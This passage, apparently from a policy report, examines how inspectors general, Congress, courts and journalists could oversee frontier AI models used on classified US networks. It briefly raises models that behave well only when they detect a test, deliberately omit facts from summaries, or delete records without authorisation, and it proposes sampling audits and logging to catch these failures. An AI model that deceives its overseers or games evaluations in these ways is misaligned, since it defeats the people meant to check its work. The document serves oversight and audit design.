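*Guardrails for Democracy* (2026), a Liberal Currents chapter that argues for stronger watchdogs, reports that Trump dismissed 18 inspectors general in 2025. The Pentagon's inspector general, Robert Storch, was among them. After Trump dismissed five inspectors general in his first term, Congress required presidents to give it 30 days' notice and specific reasons before dismissing one. Trump did not give that notice in 2025.

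Some of the dismissed officials sued. The judge agreed that Trump had broken the law but refused to reinstate them, because Trump could send Congress the required notice and dismiss them again 30 days later. Liberal Currents concludes that the ruling reduced the notice rule to "a nullity". That is slightly overstated, since a notice would still give Congress a month to ask what an inspector general had been investigating. But inspectors general now know that the rule does not protect their jobs.

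The same chapter describes another case, in which a congressman alleged in a letter that the administration had dismissed the federal housing regulator's acting inspector general for telling Congress about the office's work. If that is true, the risk extends to acting officials who do what the law requires.

Vacancies weaken the offices more slowly. An acting official can usually fill a vacant post for 210 days, or 300 if it falls empty around a change of president. After that, no acting official can serve until the president nominates someone. The rule gives presidents a reason to fill jobs they care about, but a president who doesn't want a watchdog can leave the post empty. Trump has filled some watchdog posts, and in October 2025 the Senate confirmed Christopher Fox as inspector general of the intelligence community. According to Liberal Currents, many other posts have an acting official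 or nobody.

The remaining staff can still criticise powerful people. In December 2025 the Pentagon inspector general's office, then under an acting head, published a report on Hegseth's use of the messaging app Signal to share details of strikes in Yemen. It concluded that he had created a risk to the operation. Hegseth declined an interview, and Signal had automatically deleted some of the messages, so investigators relied partly on copies that *The Atlantic* had published.

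Overseeing AI also competes with the office's ordinary work. In November 2026, days after the Pentagon failed its ninth financial audit in a row, the office ranked fraud and getting a clean audit among the department's most pressing challenges (Sampson, 2026, *Watchdog flags fraud, failed Pentagon audit as defense priorities*).

### Civil liberties officers

A 2007 law requires the Pentagon, the CIA, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and several other bodies to appoint a senior officer for privacy and civil liberties. Congress later extended the requirement to the NSA. These officers advise the agency head on new programmes, review existing ones and handle complaints. The law entitles them to see the records they need, and they report regularly to Congress and the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board.

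Civil liberties offices are the watchdogs most likely to hear about an AI tool before anyone uses it. If the NSA planned to run a model over intercepted messages, its civil liberties officer could ask what the model would do with Americans' names and suggest a filter. An inspector general would probably get involved after something had gone wrong.

However, the agency head chooses the officer and can ignore the officer's advice. The officer cannot subpoena a company for its logs. The officer's job is to protect people's rights, so they would have little reason to examine a model that invented a source in a report on a foreign missile programme, unless the mistake affected someone's privacy or liberty.

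Some of these offices have come under pressure since 2025. In March of that year, the Department of Homeland Security moved to close its civil rights and civil liberties office, then said after a lawsuit that it would continue the office's legally required work. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence repeatedly cut staff in 2026 under its acting head, Bill Pulte, before the Senate confirmed Jay Clayton as director in July (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Senate confirms Clayton as Trump's next intelligence director*). It is unclear how many of the lost posts dealt with civil liberties.

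### The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board

The Board is separate from the agencies it reviews. It has five seats with six-year terms, and no more than three members can be from the same party. Members can read classified records and interview officials, but Congress has barred them from demanding information about covert action.

The Board's main job is to review what the government does to protect the country from terrorism. It could therefore examine a model that suggests names for a terrorist watch list, but generally not one that helps analysts follow a foreign navy. PCLOB's *Current Oversight Projects* lists one broader task, reviewing whether intelligence agencies' procedures meet the privacy safeguards that Executive Order 14086 sets for signals intelligence. If the NSA used a model to sort foreigners' messages, that review could in principle cover it.

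The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board announced a public forum on AI in counterterrorism for July 2024 and asked for comments (PCLOB, 2024). But none of the projects it currently lists concerns frontier models. The closest is a review of facial recognition and other biometric technology in aviation security.

#### One member out of five

In January 2025, Trump removed the Board's three Democrats, leaving Beth Williams, a Republican, as its only member. The Cato Institute (2026) points out that the Board cannot begin new investigations or issue reports in its own name without a quorum of three. Its staff can still publish reports under rules the Board adopted in October 2024, while it had a quorum.

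Two of the dismissed members, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, sued the following month. In May 2025, a federal judge ruled their dismissals illegal, according to Nextgov's *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body* (2025). Six weeks later, the D.C. Circuit suspended that ruling in *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2025). The court then put the case on hold until the Supreme Court decided whether Trump could dismiss a member of the Federal Trade Commission, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeal of Trump’s Privacy-Board Firings Put on Hold by D.C. Cir* (2025).

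That decision, *Trump v. Slaughter* (June 2026), gave presidents "unlimited authority" to fire members of independent agencies, according to Law360's *Justices Won't Hear MSPB Case After Slaughter Decision*. The Board members' case was still open on 13 November, when *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog* (James, 2026) urged the judges to rule for them. Four days later, a D.C. Circuit panel considered removals at two small government boards in light of *Slaughter*, according to *DC Circuit weighs Trump’s takeover of two agencies after Slaughter ruling* (Birle, 2026). As of early December, no ruling settling the Board's position appears to be public.

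*Slaughter* makes a victory for LeBlanc and Felten unlikely, although their supporters can argue that the Board only investigates and advises, whereas the Federal Trade Commission makes and enforces rules. Even a victory would not restore the quorum. Felten's term, including the extra year the law allows, ended in January 2026, so only LeBlanc could return, which would give the Board two members. The Board will lack a quorum until the president nominates more members and the Senate confirms them.

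#### Can one member do the work?

Williams argues that the Board's work remains meaningful. In remarks quoted in Hendrix's *Watching the Watchers*, she notes that the Board previously had only one or two members in 2017–18 and 2021–22.

Recent reports from the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) give some support to both sides. In April 2026 its staff published the *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026), about a law that lets agencies collect foreigners' communications without a warrant. The report largely praised the programme and warned that the FBI might miss threats if it searched the data for Americans' information too rarely. Jake Laperruque of the Center for Democracy and Technology called it "not a real PCLOB report", according to Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026).

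In 2023, when the Board had a quorum, its Democratic majority recommended that agencies get a court's approval before reviewing Americans' communications, although a Democratic administration opposed the idea, as Eric Tucker reported.

The current staff do not always side with the agencies, however. In another report, listed in PCLOB's *Events and Press*, they found that the FBI's process for ranking domestic terrorism threats "lacks rigor and clarity". They could also criticise the FBI's use of AI. But without a quorum, the Board could not open a new investigation into a frontier model even if Williams wanted one.

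### What the published reviews examined

The Pentagon's inspector general reviewed AI projects before frontier models reached classified networks. In 2020 the office checked how the department governed these projects and protected their data, and found basic security lapses such as weak passwords. In 2022 it examined how officials managed the contracts for Project Maven, the programme that developed the Maven software.

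In December 2024, the Justice Department's inspector general issued a more relevant audit of how the FBI and the Drug Enforcement Administration, which both have roles in the intelligence community, were adopting AI. The review included their policies, recruitment, data systems and purchasing. Both agencies had started adopting AI, but the auditors found obstacles such as a shortage of specialists and old computer systems. The FBI also had trouble telling when a supplier had built AI into software it was buying. If an agency doesn't know that its software contains a model, it cannot test the model or list it in an inventory.

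Congress had asked for this kind of audit across the intelligence community, so classified counterparts probably exist.

In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general reported that the department had written AI policies but lacked some of the processes needed to ensure its offices followed them. The department agreed with the inspector general's recommendations.

In the latest review, GAO found that the Pentagon office in charge of the military's responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026 (Oliverio, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*, 2026). GAO also surveyed ten parts of the Pentagon about one AI project each. Four said that none of their project's requirements matched the department's principles for responsible AI. Three were unsure whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's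 output (EconoTimes, *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases*, 2026).

Ten selected projects cannot represent the whole Pentagon. The respondents were also describing their own work, but if anything that gave them a reason to overstate their safeguards, so their admissions are fairly credible.

None of these reviews measured how often a frontier model invents sources, ignores instructions or misleads its users. An inspector general may have done so in a classified audit. Inspectors general send Congress summaries of their work twice a year, and some offices publish unclassified versions, where readers can look for signs of such an audit.

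### A precedent from 2009

Inspectors general can review a secret programme and report on it publicly when Congress gives them a clear order. In October 2001 President George W. Bush secretly authorised the NSA to intercept some international communications of people in the United States without a court order. The NSA's inspector general was not cleared to know about the programme until August 2002. The *New York Times* revealed part of it in December 2005. In 2008 Congress ordered the inspectors general of the Pentagon, the Justice Department, the CIA, the NSA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence to review it, and they published an unclassified report in July 2009.

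The inspectors general read records that were otherwise closed to anyone outside the programme and interviewed about 200 people. They reported that the Justice Department had relied on a single lawyer, John Yoo, for its first legal assessment, and the department's inspector general called that reliance inappropriate. Most of the intelligence officials they interviewed struggled to name specific successes to which the programme had directly contributed. Several former senior officials refused to be interviewed, including former CIA director George Tenet and former attorney general John Ashcroft.

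The report came too late to stop the programme. The administration had moved it under the surveillance court's orders in 2007, and Congress had already rewritten the law. The published version also referred to "other intelligence activities" without describing them. These included the bulk collection of Americans' phone records, which continued until 2015, two years after Edward Snowden leaked documents about it.

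Inspectors general could probably investigate a classified AI programme just as thoroughly. Delay would be a bigger problem than it was in 2009, because agencies replace their models much faster than they replace surveillance programmes. Nearly eight years passed between Bush's order and the public report. After a similar delay, a report on a frontier model would describe one that no agency had used for years. The history also suggests that an inquiry is much more likely once the public learns from a leak or a whistleblower's complaint that something is wrong.

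### What an audit of a model would need

Auditors normally compare what they find with a written standard. An auditor checking a network's security can use NIST's controls, but has much less guidance for checking a model's accuracy. The 2024 framework is gone and has no public replacement, though an inspector general could still hold an agency to its own rules or its contract with the supplier. However, GAO's survey indicates that some projects have few relevant requirements to check.

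An auditor also needs records. An inspector general can review the model's prompts and answers months later if the agency keeps them, but a list of who logged in omits most of the evidence. It is unclear how long agencies store these records on classified networks. The investigators in the Signal case could turn to a magazine for missing messages, but nobody outside a top-secret network would have a copy of an analyst's conversation with a model.

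Expertise is the third requirement. For many inspector general posts, the law lists the fields of expertise that can qualify a candidate: accounting, auditing, financial analysis, law, management analysis, public administration and investigations. Computing is not on the list. The offices can hire technical staff, but they must compete for them with AI companies and the agencies they audit.

#### Checking summaries by hand

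The shortage of AI specialists may matter less than it seems for finding ordinary mistakes. Suppose an agency's analysts used a model to write 100,000 summaries of intelligence reports last year. An inspector general picks 600 at random, and cleared auditors check whether each cited report exists. At ten minutes a summary, this takes 100 hours. They find six summaries that cite a report that does not exist.

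That is 1% of the sample. Because the sample covers only 600 of the year's summaries, the true rate could reasonably be anywhere from about 0.4% to 2.2%, or roughly 400 to 2,200 faulty summaries in the year. This estimate is precise enough to show that the agency has a problem and to justify a simple automatic check on report numbers. The auditors would need access to the database but would not need to know how the model works.

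By sampling real work, the auditors would also avoid two weaknesses of pre-deployment tests: unrealistic prompts and models that behave well only when they detect a test.

Checking for deception would be much harder. If a model deliberately left a fact out of a summary, the auditors would have to read the original reports to notice the omission, and they would still not know whether it was deliberate. To find out, they would need specialists, perhaps on loan from a national laboratory, who could rerun the same task under different conditions. They would also need a copy of the model, so they would have to start before the agency deleted it.

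### Are the existing watchdogs enough?

Defenders of the existing system can point out that inspectors general are the only reviewers who already have clearances, secure offices and a broad legal right to the records. A new AI watchdog would take years to acquire these. Each additional organisation with access to classified logs also raises the risk of a leak, which is one of the Pentagon's reasons for keeping developers out. Congress could instead order a joint audit of frontier models, as it ordered the joint surveillance review in 2008, and give the inspectors general money for technical staff.

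This argument is convincing for routine errors. An audit of invented sources would embarrass an agency without threatening anyone's career, and most agency heads would have good reason to want the results. The existing offices could begin one without a new law.

The case for relying on inspectors general is less convincing when the agency's leaders or the president approved the use in question. An inspector general might need to investigate whether the Pentagon broke the surveillance terms in OpenAI's contract, or whether AI helped select the school in Minab as a target. Even if the inspector general's office had the necessary clearances, the defense secretary could try to block either inquiry on national security grounds, and the president could dismiss the person leading it.

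Liberal Currents proposes giving inspectors general fixed terms and allowing presidents to remove them only for cause. If a post stayed empty for more than 120 days, a court would appoint a temporary replacement. *Slaughter* may make limits on removal harder to defend, since the Supreme Court has rejected them for the heads of independent agencies. Liberal Currents argues that inspectors general differ from other officials because they advise Congress and make no policy. The Board's members could make much the same argument, so their case may give an early sign of whether judges accept it.

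## How much can Congress learn about classified AI?

Members of Congress have a right to learn more about classified AI than anyone else outside the executive branch, but few can fully use that right. The intelligence committees can ask an agency almost anything about how it uses a frontier model. Congress's main AI provisions for 2026 require the Pentagon to report on autonomous weapons and its plans for assessing models, but none requires an agency to tell Congress how often its models are wrong. A Senate bill for 2027 would require intelligence agencies to report new uses of AI twice a year, in classified form.

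### Who may know what

Members of Congress do not need security clearances, because their office entitles them to see classified information. In practice, their access depends on which committees they sit on.

| Group | What it can learn about classified AI | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence committees (fewer than 50 of 535 members) | Almost any use by an intelligence agency | The president can withhold news of a covert action from most of their members |
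| Gang of Eight (party leaders in both chambers, plus the chair and senior minority member of each intelligence committee) | Uses in the most sensitive covert actions | They often cannot consult staff |
| Armed services committees | Military uses, including those in most special access programmes | Only the chair and senior minority member hear details of the most secret programmes |
| Appropriations committees | Spending on AI, including secret budgets | They deal mainly with money |
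| Other members | What a committee or agency agrees to show them | They have to know what to ask for |

By law, the intelligence agencies must keep the intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" and report any "significant intelligence failure". If a model's error led to a false warning of a missile launch, the committees should therefore hear about it. But the agency would decide whether a failure was significant, and it might not know that a model had caused it.

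What Congress can learn about a model depends partly on how it is used. If the NSA uses it to summarise intercepted messages, every member of both intelligence committees can ask about its mistakes. If the CIA uses the same model to plan a covert action, the president may choose to tell only the Gang of Eight. The Pentagon plans to extend frontier models to special access programmes, and the defense secretary can exempt some of those programmes from normal reporting.

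Members rely on cleared staff to read technical documents, so a briefing without staff may be of little use. In 2003 Senator Jay Rockefeller was one of the few members briefed on the Bush administration's secret surveillance programme. He wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney that he could not evaluate it, because he was "neither a technician nor an attorney" and could not consult anyone who was.

Members who see secret material generally cannot pass it on to colleagues. In 2011 the Justice Department prepared a classified paper on the bulk collection of phone records for all members to read before a vote. The House Intelligence Committee did not make it available to the rest of the House.

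Some intelligence legislation is secret. According to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, the classified list of approved spending has the legal status of public law. The president and the appropriations committees receive the list, and any senator may read it under Senate rules. Funding for frontier models could appear in the list without the public knowing.

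### The Government Accountability Office

GAO could supply some of the missing expertise. It has staff with security clearances and broad access to Pentagon records, and it has already found gaps in the Pentagon's oversight of AI.

GAO's access to intelligence agencies is much weaker. GAO can usually sue an agency that refuses to hand over records, but not when the records concern activities that the president has designated as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence. Under a 2011 directive from the director of national intelligence, intelligence agencies are generally to cooperate with GAO but normally to withhold information about core intelligence work, which the intelligence committees oversee. GAO could probably review how an intelligence agency hires AI specialists, but the agency could refuse to show it how often a model misread intercepted messages.

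Congress has not always used the access GAO does have. In 2008 GAO's head, David Walker, told senators that GAO still had space at the NSA but did not use it, because nobody in Congress was asking for reviews there.

### Deeks's double black box

Ashley Deeks, a University of Virginia law professor and former National Security Council lawyer, argues that AI and secrecy make each other harder to oversee. In *The Double Black Box*, a Just Security essay that preceded her 2025 book of the same name, she describes secret decision-making as one black box because outsiders cannot see how officials reach a decision. She calls AI a second black box because even a model's users and programmers generally cannot tell why it gave a particular answer.

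Suppose a committee wants to know whether a strike was lawful. If officials decided without AI, the main difficulty is getting the file, which should contain their reasons. If they relied on a model, the file may contain a recommendation that nobody can fully explain. Deeks argues that this makes it harder to judge whether the decision was legal or wise, to assign blame for mistakes, and to make the government justify itself.

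She expects this to weaken each of the usual checks. Government lawyers will struggle to trace the data behind a model, especially if a contractor trained it. Courts already tend to defer to the executive on national security. Legislators may not know that an intelligence report came from a model, or how much autonomy a failed weapon had, so they may not know which incidents to investigate. They may also be reluctant to investigate, since both parties see AI as essential to competition with China.

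Deeks's main proposal is a "framework statute" for high-risk national security AI, modelled on the covert action law, under which the president must approve each operation and report it to Congress. If Congress cannot agree on that, she wants it to at least require reports like those presidents send within 48 hours of committing forces to hostilities. She also proposes a joint congressional committee on AI with permanent staff, and a review process inside the executive branch for high-risk tools.

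Her other substitutes are outside the federal government. Allies see some of the tools that American forces use and can make their cooperation conditional. Technology companies understand the models and control part of the supply. The public can influence the commercial products that secret versions are made from.

#### Objections

Patel (2025), in *Peering into the ‘Double Black Box’ of National Security and AI*, supports more reporting but questions whether the covert action law is a good model. A covert action is a distinct event that a president can approve and report, whereas a model in a battlefield headquarters may run all day and produce thousands of answers. Congress would have to choose which answers to hear about, and its members and staff may lack the expertise to judge them.

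Congress could avoid part of this problem by asking about the uses of a model instead of its individual answers. An agency that planned to rank targets with a model could report the plan, describe its tests, and report again if the error rate rose.

Patel, who co-directs a national security programme at the Brennan Center, also doubted that technology companies would restrain the government, since they were promoting military AI and warning against regulation. Anthropic's refusal to drop two of its limits in 2026 showed that a company will sometimes resist the government, but the Pentagon then found other suppliers. A company's refusal is therefore a weak substitute for oversight by a congressional committee.

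Deeks calls for "radical transparency" about why the military uses AI and how the military tests it. Patel was not optimistic, and suggested that agencies also publish unclassified summaries of their lists of high-impact AI. President Trump has since rescinded the memorandum that required those lists.

The metaphor may also exaggerate how much a model's opacity matters. Overseers need to know what people asked a model, what it answered and how often it was wrong, but seldom how it works internally. Logs can give investigators an exact record of the questions and answers, which an analyst's memory usually can't. Cleared auditors can estimate the error rate by checking a sample. Opacity is a much bigger problem when someone has to explain a single decision, such as why a model ranked one building above another as a target. For everyday errors, the main obstacle is secrecy, which determines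 who may see the logs.

### What the Anthropic notices left out

The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic in March 2026 is a rare case in which the public can check what officials told Congress. Section 3252, one of the two statutes Defense Secretary Hegseth used, allows an exclusion only if no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. It also requires the secretary to notify committees of Congress and explain the risk and the basis for the decision.

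Hegseth sent letters to the committees. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the letters did not describe what less intrusive measures the Pentagon had considered, and nothing else in the government's record addressed the question. Members could not tell from them whether the Pentagon had considered, for example, keeping Claude for routine analysis while barring it from weapons systems.

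The notice also came too late for members to influence the decision. The court listed it among the steps a secretary must take before making a designation, but Hegseth sent the letters only when he signed the designation, four days after announcing it. The government later conceded that it had made procedural errors, and Judge Lin held that they were not harmless.

This was one notice, written during a public contract dispute, so it may not be typical. But the Pentagon had less reason to be vague about a dispute already in the newspapers than it would have about a secret operation. The omission became public because Anthropic sued and the government had to file its records in court.

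### Letters from members

Members who want more information often write to the Pentagon. In March 2026, Senator Banks asked Hegseth for a staff briefing within 60 days on a new committee meant to prepare the department for advanced AI. Senator Gallego sent a letter on autonomous weapons in June, and Senator Warren requested the AI contracts in July.

None of these letters appears to have received a public answer. The Pentagon may have replied privately or in a classified briefing, so the lack of a public answer is only weak evidence that it ignored the senators.

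Better evidence that agencies sometimes ignore Congress comes from a case that did not involve AI. Congress had required by law that the director of national intelligence and the defense secretary set up a working group on lessons from the war in Ukraine. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Joint Explanatory Statement to Accompany the Intelligence Authorization Act* for 2026 says that the group did not exist and that the intelligence agencies had been "unresponsive to repeated congressional inquiries". This happened even though the intelligence committees have the best access in Congress.

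Congress can respond by putting pressure on officials. For example, the Senate's 2027 defence bill contains many reporting requirements and restricts some officials' travel until they meet set objectives (Field, 2026, *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*).

### What the 2026 acts require

Each year Congress passes a defence authorisation act, which sets policy for the Pentagon, and usually an intelligence authorisation act. It enacted both for 2026 as a single law in December 2025. The table lists the main AI provisions, drawing on *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) and the text of the act. The "defence committees" are the armed services and appropriations committees of both chambers.

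| Enacted provision | What Congress must receive | Recipient | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1061, autonomous weapons | Notice within 30 days of any waiver of Directive 3000.09, with the reason, the weapon and the expected duration | Defence committees | Unclassified, with an optional classified annex |
| Section 1513, security rules for AI contractors | A progress update, due 16 June 2026 | Defence committees | Status update |
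| Section 1533, model assessment | A briefing within 30 days of each main step | Defence committees | Briefing, with no classification specified |
| Section 1534, isolated environments for trying out AI | A briefing on goals, due 1 August 2026 | Defence committees | Briefing |
| Section 1535, committee on advanced AI | A report on policy, risks and adversaries, due 31 January 2027 | Relevant committees | Written report |
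| Section 6602, performance of intelligence AI | No report specified | None | None |
| Section 6603, testing of intelligence AI | No report specified | None | None |

Section 1061 is the most specific provision. It adds to an earlier law that requires annual reports until 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. But Congress would learn little from it about most frontier models, because the directive does not cover them.

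The briefings under section 1533 are more relevant, but the law requires them to cover only the "status" of the work. An official could comply by telling the committees that a team had finished its testing framework, without giving them any test results.

Section 1535 requires the committee that Banks asked about. As of 30 June, no public document showed whether the Pentagon had set it up by the April deadline. Basumallik and colleagues note that the committee has no staff or budget of its own and might meet only three or four times before its report is due. They add that Congress set almost no deadlines for the 11 months between the report and the committee's closure, so members of Congress would have to press for results.

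Members of Congress who want to know how well models work on classified networks should probably start with section 6602. It requires the head of each intelligence agency to track the performance of the agency's AI, including its efficacy, safety and lawfulness, according to ETO AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6602 ("Artificial intelligence development and usage by intelligence community")* (2025). In section 6603, Congress also ordered testing standards for these agencies. Neither section requires agencies to send the results to legislators, but the intelligence committees can ask for them, and an agency that has complied with the law should have some to provide.

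### What the 2027 bills would add

No final version of the 2027 acts appears to be public as of early December 2026. The House passed its defence bill in July by 216 votes to 212 (Williams 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). As of mid-October, the Senate's version had passed only its committee (Cooper and Burke 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*). Each chamber's intelligence committee has also approved a bill.

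The most detailed proposals on classified AI are in the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026).

| Proposed provision | What Congress would receive | Recipient | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 702, lethal targeting | A report within 180 days on which AI tools agencies use, for what, how autonomous they are and whether a person must check their output | Intelligence committees | Unclassified, with an optional classified annex |
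| Section 703, incidents and AI agents | No report specified | None | None |
| Section 705, novel uses | A report every 180 days on uses that agencies are considering for the next year, with their risks and tests | Intelligence committees | Classified |
| Section 706, labels on AI output used in targeting | No report specified | None | None |
| Sections 707 and 708, research on accidental escalation and hostile AI | Briefings on findings | Intelligence committees | Briefing |

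Section 705 would do the most to change what Congress knows, because the committees would hear about a use before it began. Agencies would also have to disclose which tests they still needed and whether they could pay for them. Neither the public nor most members of Congress would see this information.

Part of section 705 covers any use that executive branch policy defines as "high-impact". The committee reported the bill on 20 May, and 16 days later Trump rescinded the policy that defined high-impact uses for national security agencies. Unless the administration's new policy contains a definition, those agencies could argue that only the civilian definition remains and that it does not apply to them. They would still have to report uses missing from their existing inventories.

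The labels in section 706 could help investigators more than another report would. Each label would name the model and the task, and stay attached as the intelligence passed between agencies. If a strike hit the wrong building, investigators could see whether a model had contributed to the intelligence behind it. They would still need the logs to find out what the model got wrong.

Section 703 would make agencies track AI incidents, but only those that compromise confidentiality, integrity or availability. As with accreditation, a model inventing a source would probably not count. The section covers AI agents better, because the director of national intelligence would have to consider rules for logging agents' actions and reversing unauthorised ones. Such rules could help an agency recover reports that an agent had wrongly deleted.

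The House intelligence bill would create a chief AI officer for the intelligence community and give the community's inspector general new powers, according to Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill* (2026). The committee approved the bill behind closed doors. ExecutiveGov reports that the bill would also greatly increase funding for frontier models in intelligence collection and cyber operations, so there would be more use of these models to oversee.

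The two defence bills concentrate on weapons. The House version would require the Pentagon to identify the commanders responsible for authorising, supervising and ending the use of force by AI-enabled systems. The Senate version has more detailed rules for autonomous weapons. The bills also cover reporting AI incidents within the Pentagon, whereas the Banks-Gillibrand bill covers reports from contractors.

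### Subpoenas and hearings from January 2027

Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027, which will let them choose the committee chairs, schedule hearings and issue subpoenas. Their committees could order the Pentagon to produce the AI contracts that Warren, as a member of the minority, could only request.

The Pentagon could still resist a subpoena, and enforcing one against the executive branch can take years. In 2019 a House committee subpoenaed Don McGahn, a former White House counsel, who did not testify until 2021. A committee might get contracts faster from the suppliers, which have no executive privilege of their own. But suppliers cannot freely hand over classified details, and a company in Anthropic's position would have no logs to produce.

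## What can courts, journalists and whistleblowers bring to light?

Courts, journalists and whistleblowers have each revealed some facts about secret government programmes, but none does so reliably. Records requests about national security AI have produced little, and people harmed by a secret model could rarely prove it in court. Reporters have uncovered contract terms and some military uses of AI, often through unnamed sources. A cleared employee who sees a model misbehave can lawfully tell an inspector general or Congress, but the laws against retaliation were written mainly to protect reports of illegality, waste and danger to the public, and a faulty model may involve none of these.

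### Records requests

Anyone can ask a federal agency for its records under the Freedom of Information Act, and sue if the agency refuses. The act does not cover Congress, the courts or a developer's own files. Three of its nine exemptions matter most for classified AI:

- **Classified information (Exemption 1).** The agency has to show that officials properly classified the record under an executive order.
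- **Information that another statute protects (Exemption 3).** A 1959 law lets the NSA withhold almost anything about its activities, even if it is unclassified. Another law protects intelligence sources and methods.
- **Commercial information (Exemption 4).** This covers trade secrets and confidential business information that a company gave the government. Since a Supreme Court ruling in 2019, companies no longer have to show that disclosure would do them substantial competitive harm.

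If someone requests an NSA report on how often a model invents sources under the Freedom of Information Act, the agency could cite the first exemption to withhold the examples, its own statute to withhold the error rate, and the commercial exemption to withhold the developer's technical details. It must release whatever it can reasonably separate from the rest, but that might be little more than the headings.

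Executive Order 13526, issued in 2009, forbids officials to classify information to hide mistakes or avoid embarrassment. Someone who requests a record and suspects it was classified for these reasons has to persuade a judge without having seen it. Judges can read the record in private, but in national security cases they generally accept an agency's sworn explanation if it is plausible.

An agency can also refuse to say whether a record exists. In *Am. Ctr. for Law & Justice v. U.S. Nat'l Sec. Agency*, a case about alleged requests to reveal the names of Trump associates in intelligence reports, the NSA and the State Department responded this way to most of the plaintiff's records request. If the NSA answered a request for AI incident reports the same way, the requester would not learn whether there had been an incident.

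The American Civil Liberties Union, a rights group, has made at least two broad requests for records about national security AI. The first, ACLU (2021), went to nine agencies, including the CIA, the NSA and the FBI. The second, in March 2024, focused on the NSA. Among other records, it sought a joint evaluation that the Pentagon's and the NSA's inspectors general had issued in October 2022 on how the NSA was building AI into its interception of communications. Neither agency had released even a declassified version, according to ACLU (2024).

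The ACLU sued in April 2024. Its *Complaint for Injunctive Relief* (2024) points out that NSA officials had publicly celebrated finishing AI studies and roadmaps but released none of them. It is unclear what the agency has handed over since. The 2022 evaluation predates frontier models on classified networks, so even the full text would reveal little about how those models behave. It could still show what inspectors general check when they examine a secret AI system.

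The request for the White House's framework on frontier models has also failed so far, because the government withheld all 30 records it found. The Electronic Privacy Information Center had clearer success when it sued the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created to advise on AI. A judge ruled in 2019 that the commission was subject to the records law and in 2020 that it had to open its meetings. But the commission only gave advice and had no operations to protect, so its case is a poor guide to what the NSA would have to release.

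### Suing over a secret programme

A federal court will hear a case only if the person suing can show that the defendant injured them, a requirement called standing. Suppose an agency's model wrongly links a traveller to a terrorism suspect, and border officers then question her on every trip. She knows about the questioning but has never heard of the model, so she cannot easily challenge the model's error.

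In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court ruled that a group of lawyers, journalists and rights groups could not challenge NSA surveillance because they could not show that the agency was intercepting their calls or soon would. A few months later, Edward Snowden leaked an order requiring Verizon to give the NSA its customers' call records. The ACLU was a Verizon customer, so it could use the leaked order to show that the agency had its records. In 2015 an appeals court ruled in the ACLU's case that the collection was illegal.

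Plaintiffs who can show an injury may still lose to the state secrets privilege, which lets the government keep evidence out of a case if disclosure could harm national security. The head of the department must personally claim the privilege, and a judge decides whether there is a reasonable danger of such harm. If there is, the judge excludes the evidence, however badly the plaintiff needs it, and dismisses the case if it cannot fairly continue.

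The Supreme Court set out the modern rule on state secrets in 1953, after the widows of three civilians killed in a military plane crash asked for the accident report. The Air Force said the report would reveal secret equipment. The report, made public decades later, described maintenance failures and contained little about the equipment. A department could make the same mistake about a report on a model's errors, or deliberately misrepresent what the report contains.

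The ACLU and CDT argue in a brief supporting Anthropic, filed with their *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), that the government "invariably" contests standing and, if that fails, invokes the state secrets privilege. Both groups are advocates, and the ACLU has lost such cases, but a 2021 appeals court ruling supports their account. The court accepted that Wikimedia, the foundation behind Wikipedia, had enough evidence of NSA surveillance to survive the challenge to its standing, then ended the case because of the privilege.

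The traveller's lawsuit would be at least as hard, because the model's logs would be the best evidence of the error and the government would want to keep them out of court more than any other evidence.

Criminal defendants have somewhat stronger rights, because prosecutors must tell them when evidence comes from certain kinds of surveillance. However, the ACLU and CDT describe "parallel construction", in which investigators recreate the evidence from another source, concealing how they first found it. The notice rules also concern the surveillance itself, so prosecutors might not have to disclose that a model had picked the defendant out of millions of messages.

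### Why the Anthropic case is not a model

The fullest public account of a classified deployment came from a contract dispute. Anthropic's California lawsuit revealed how the Pentagon tests new versions of Claude and how little the company can see or change after delivery. Anthropic easily showed an injury because the defense secretary had publicly announced the company's exclusion.

Most suppliers would rather settle a dispute than sue an important customer. If Anthropic had accepted the Pentagon's terms in February 2026, most of these facts would probably still be unknown. OpenAI has had no such dispute with the Pentagon, and the public still depends on the company's own description of its safety stack.

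A contract lawsuit also reveals only what the two sides need to win. Anthropic's lack of remote access became important because the government had suggested the company might sabotage its model. Neither side's case depended on how often Claude was wrong, so the public learned almost nothing about that. In a future dispute, the Pentagon could invoke the state secrets privilege or ask to file more of its evidence under seal.

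### What the press has established

The evidence behind press reports on classified AI varies a great deal.

| Subject | Main evidence | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Claude in the operation to capture Maduro | Press reports, which the court record supports only in part | What Claude did |
| Google's contract terms | A leak to The Information, which Axios partly confirmed | The full text |
| AI in the Iran conflict | An official statement that US forces used "advanced AI tools" | Whether a model suggested any target, and how accurate it was |
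| The move away from Claude | On-the-record remarks by Emil Michael, who ran it | How well the replacements work |
| The Pentagon's plan to classify information with AI | A memo that reporters read. An Air Force spokesperson said the service would comply | Which models it will use |

Reporters have learned more about contracts and policies than about what the models did. Lawyers, sales staff and executives without clearances may know a contract's terms, but the logs stay on the classified network, and an official who leaks one risks prison.

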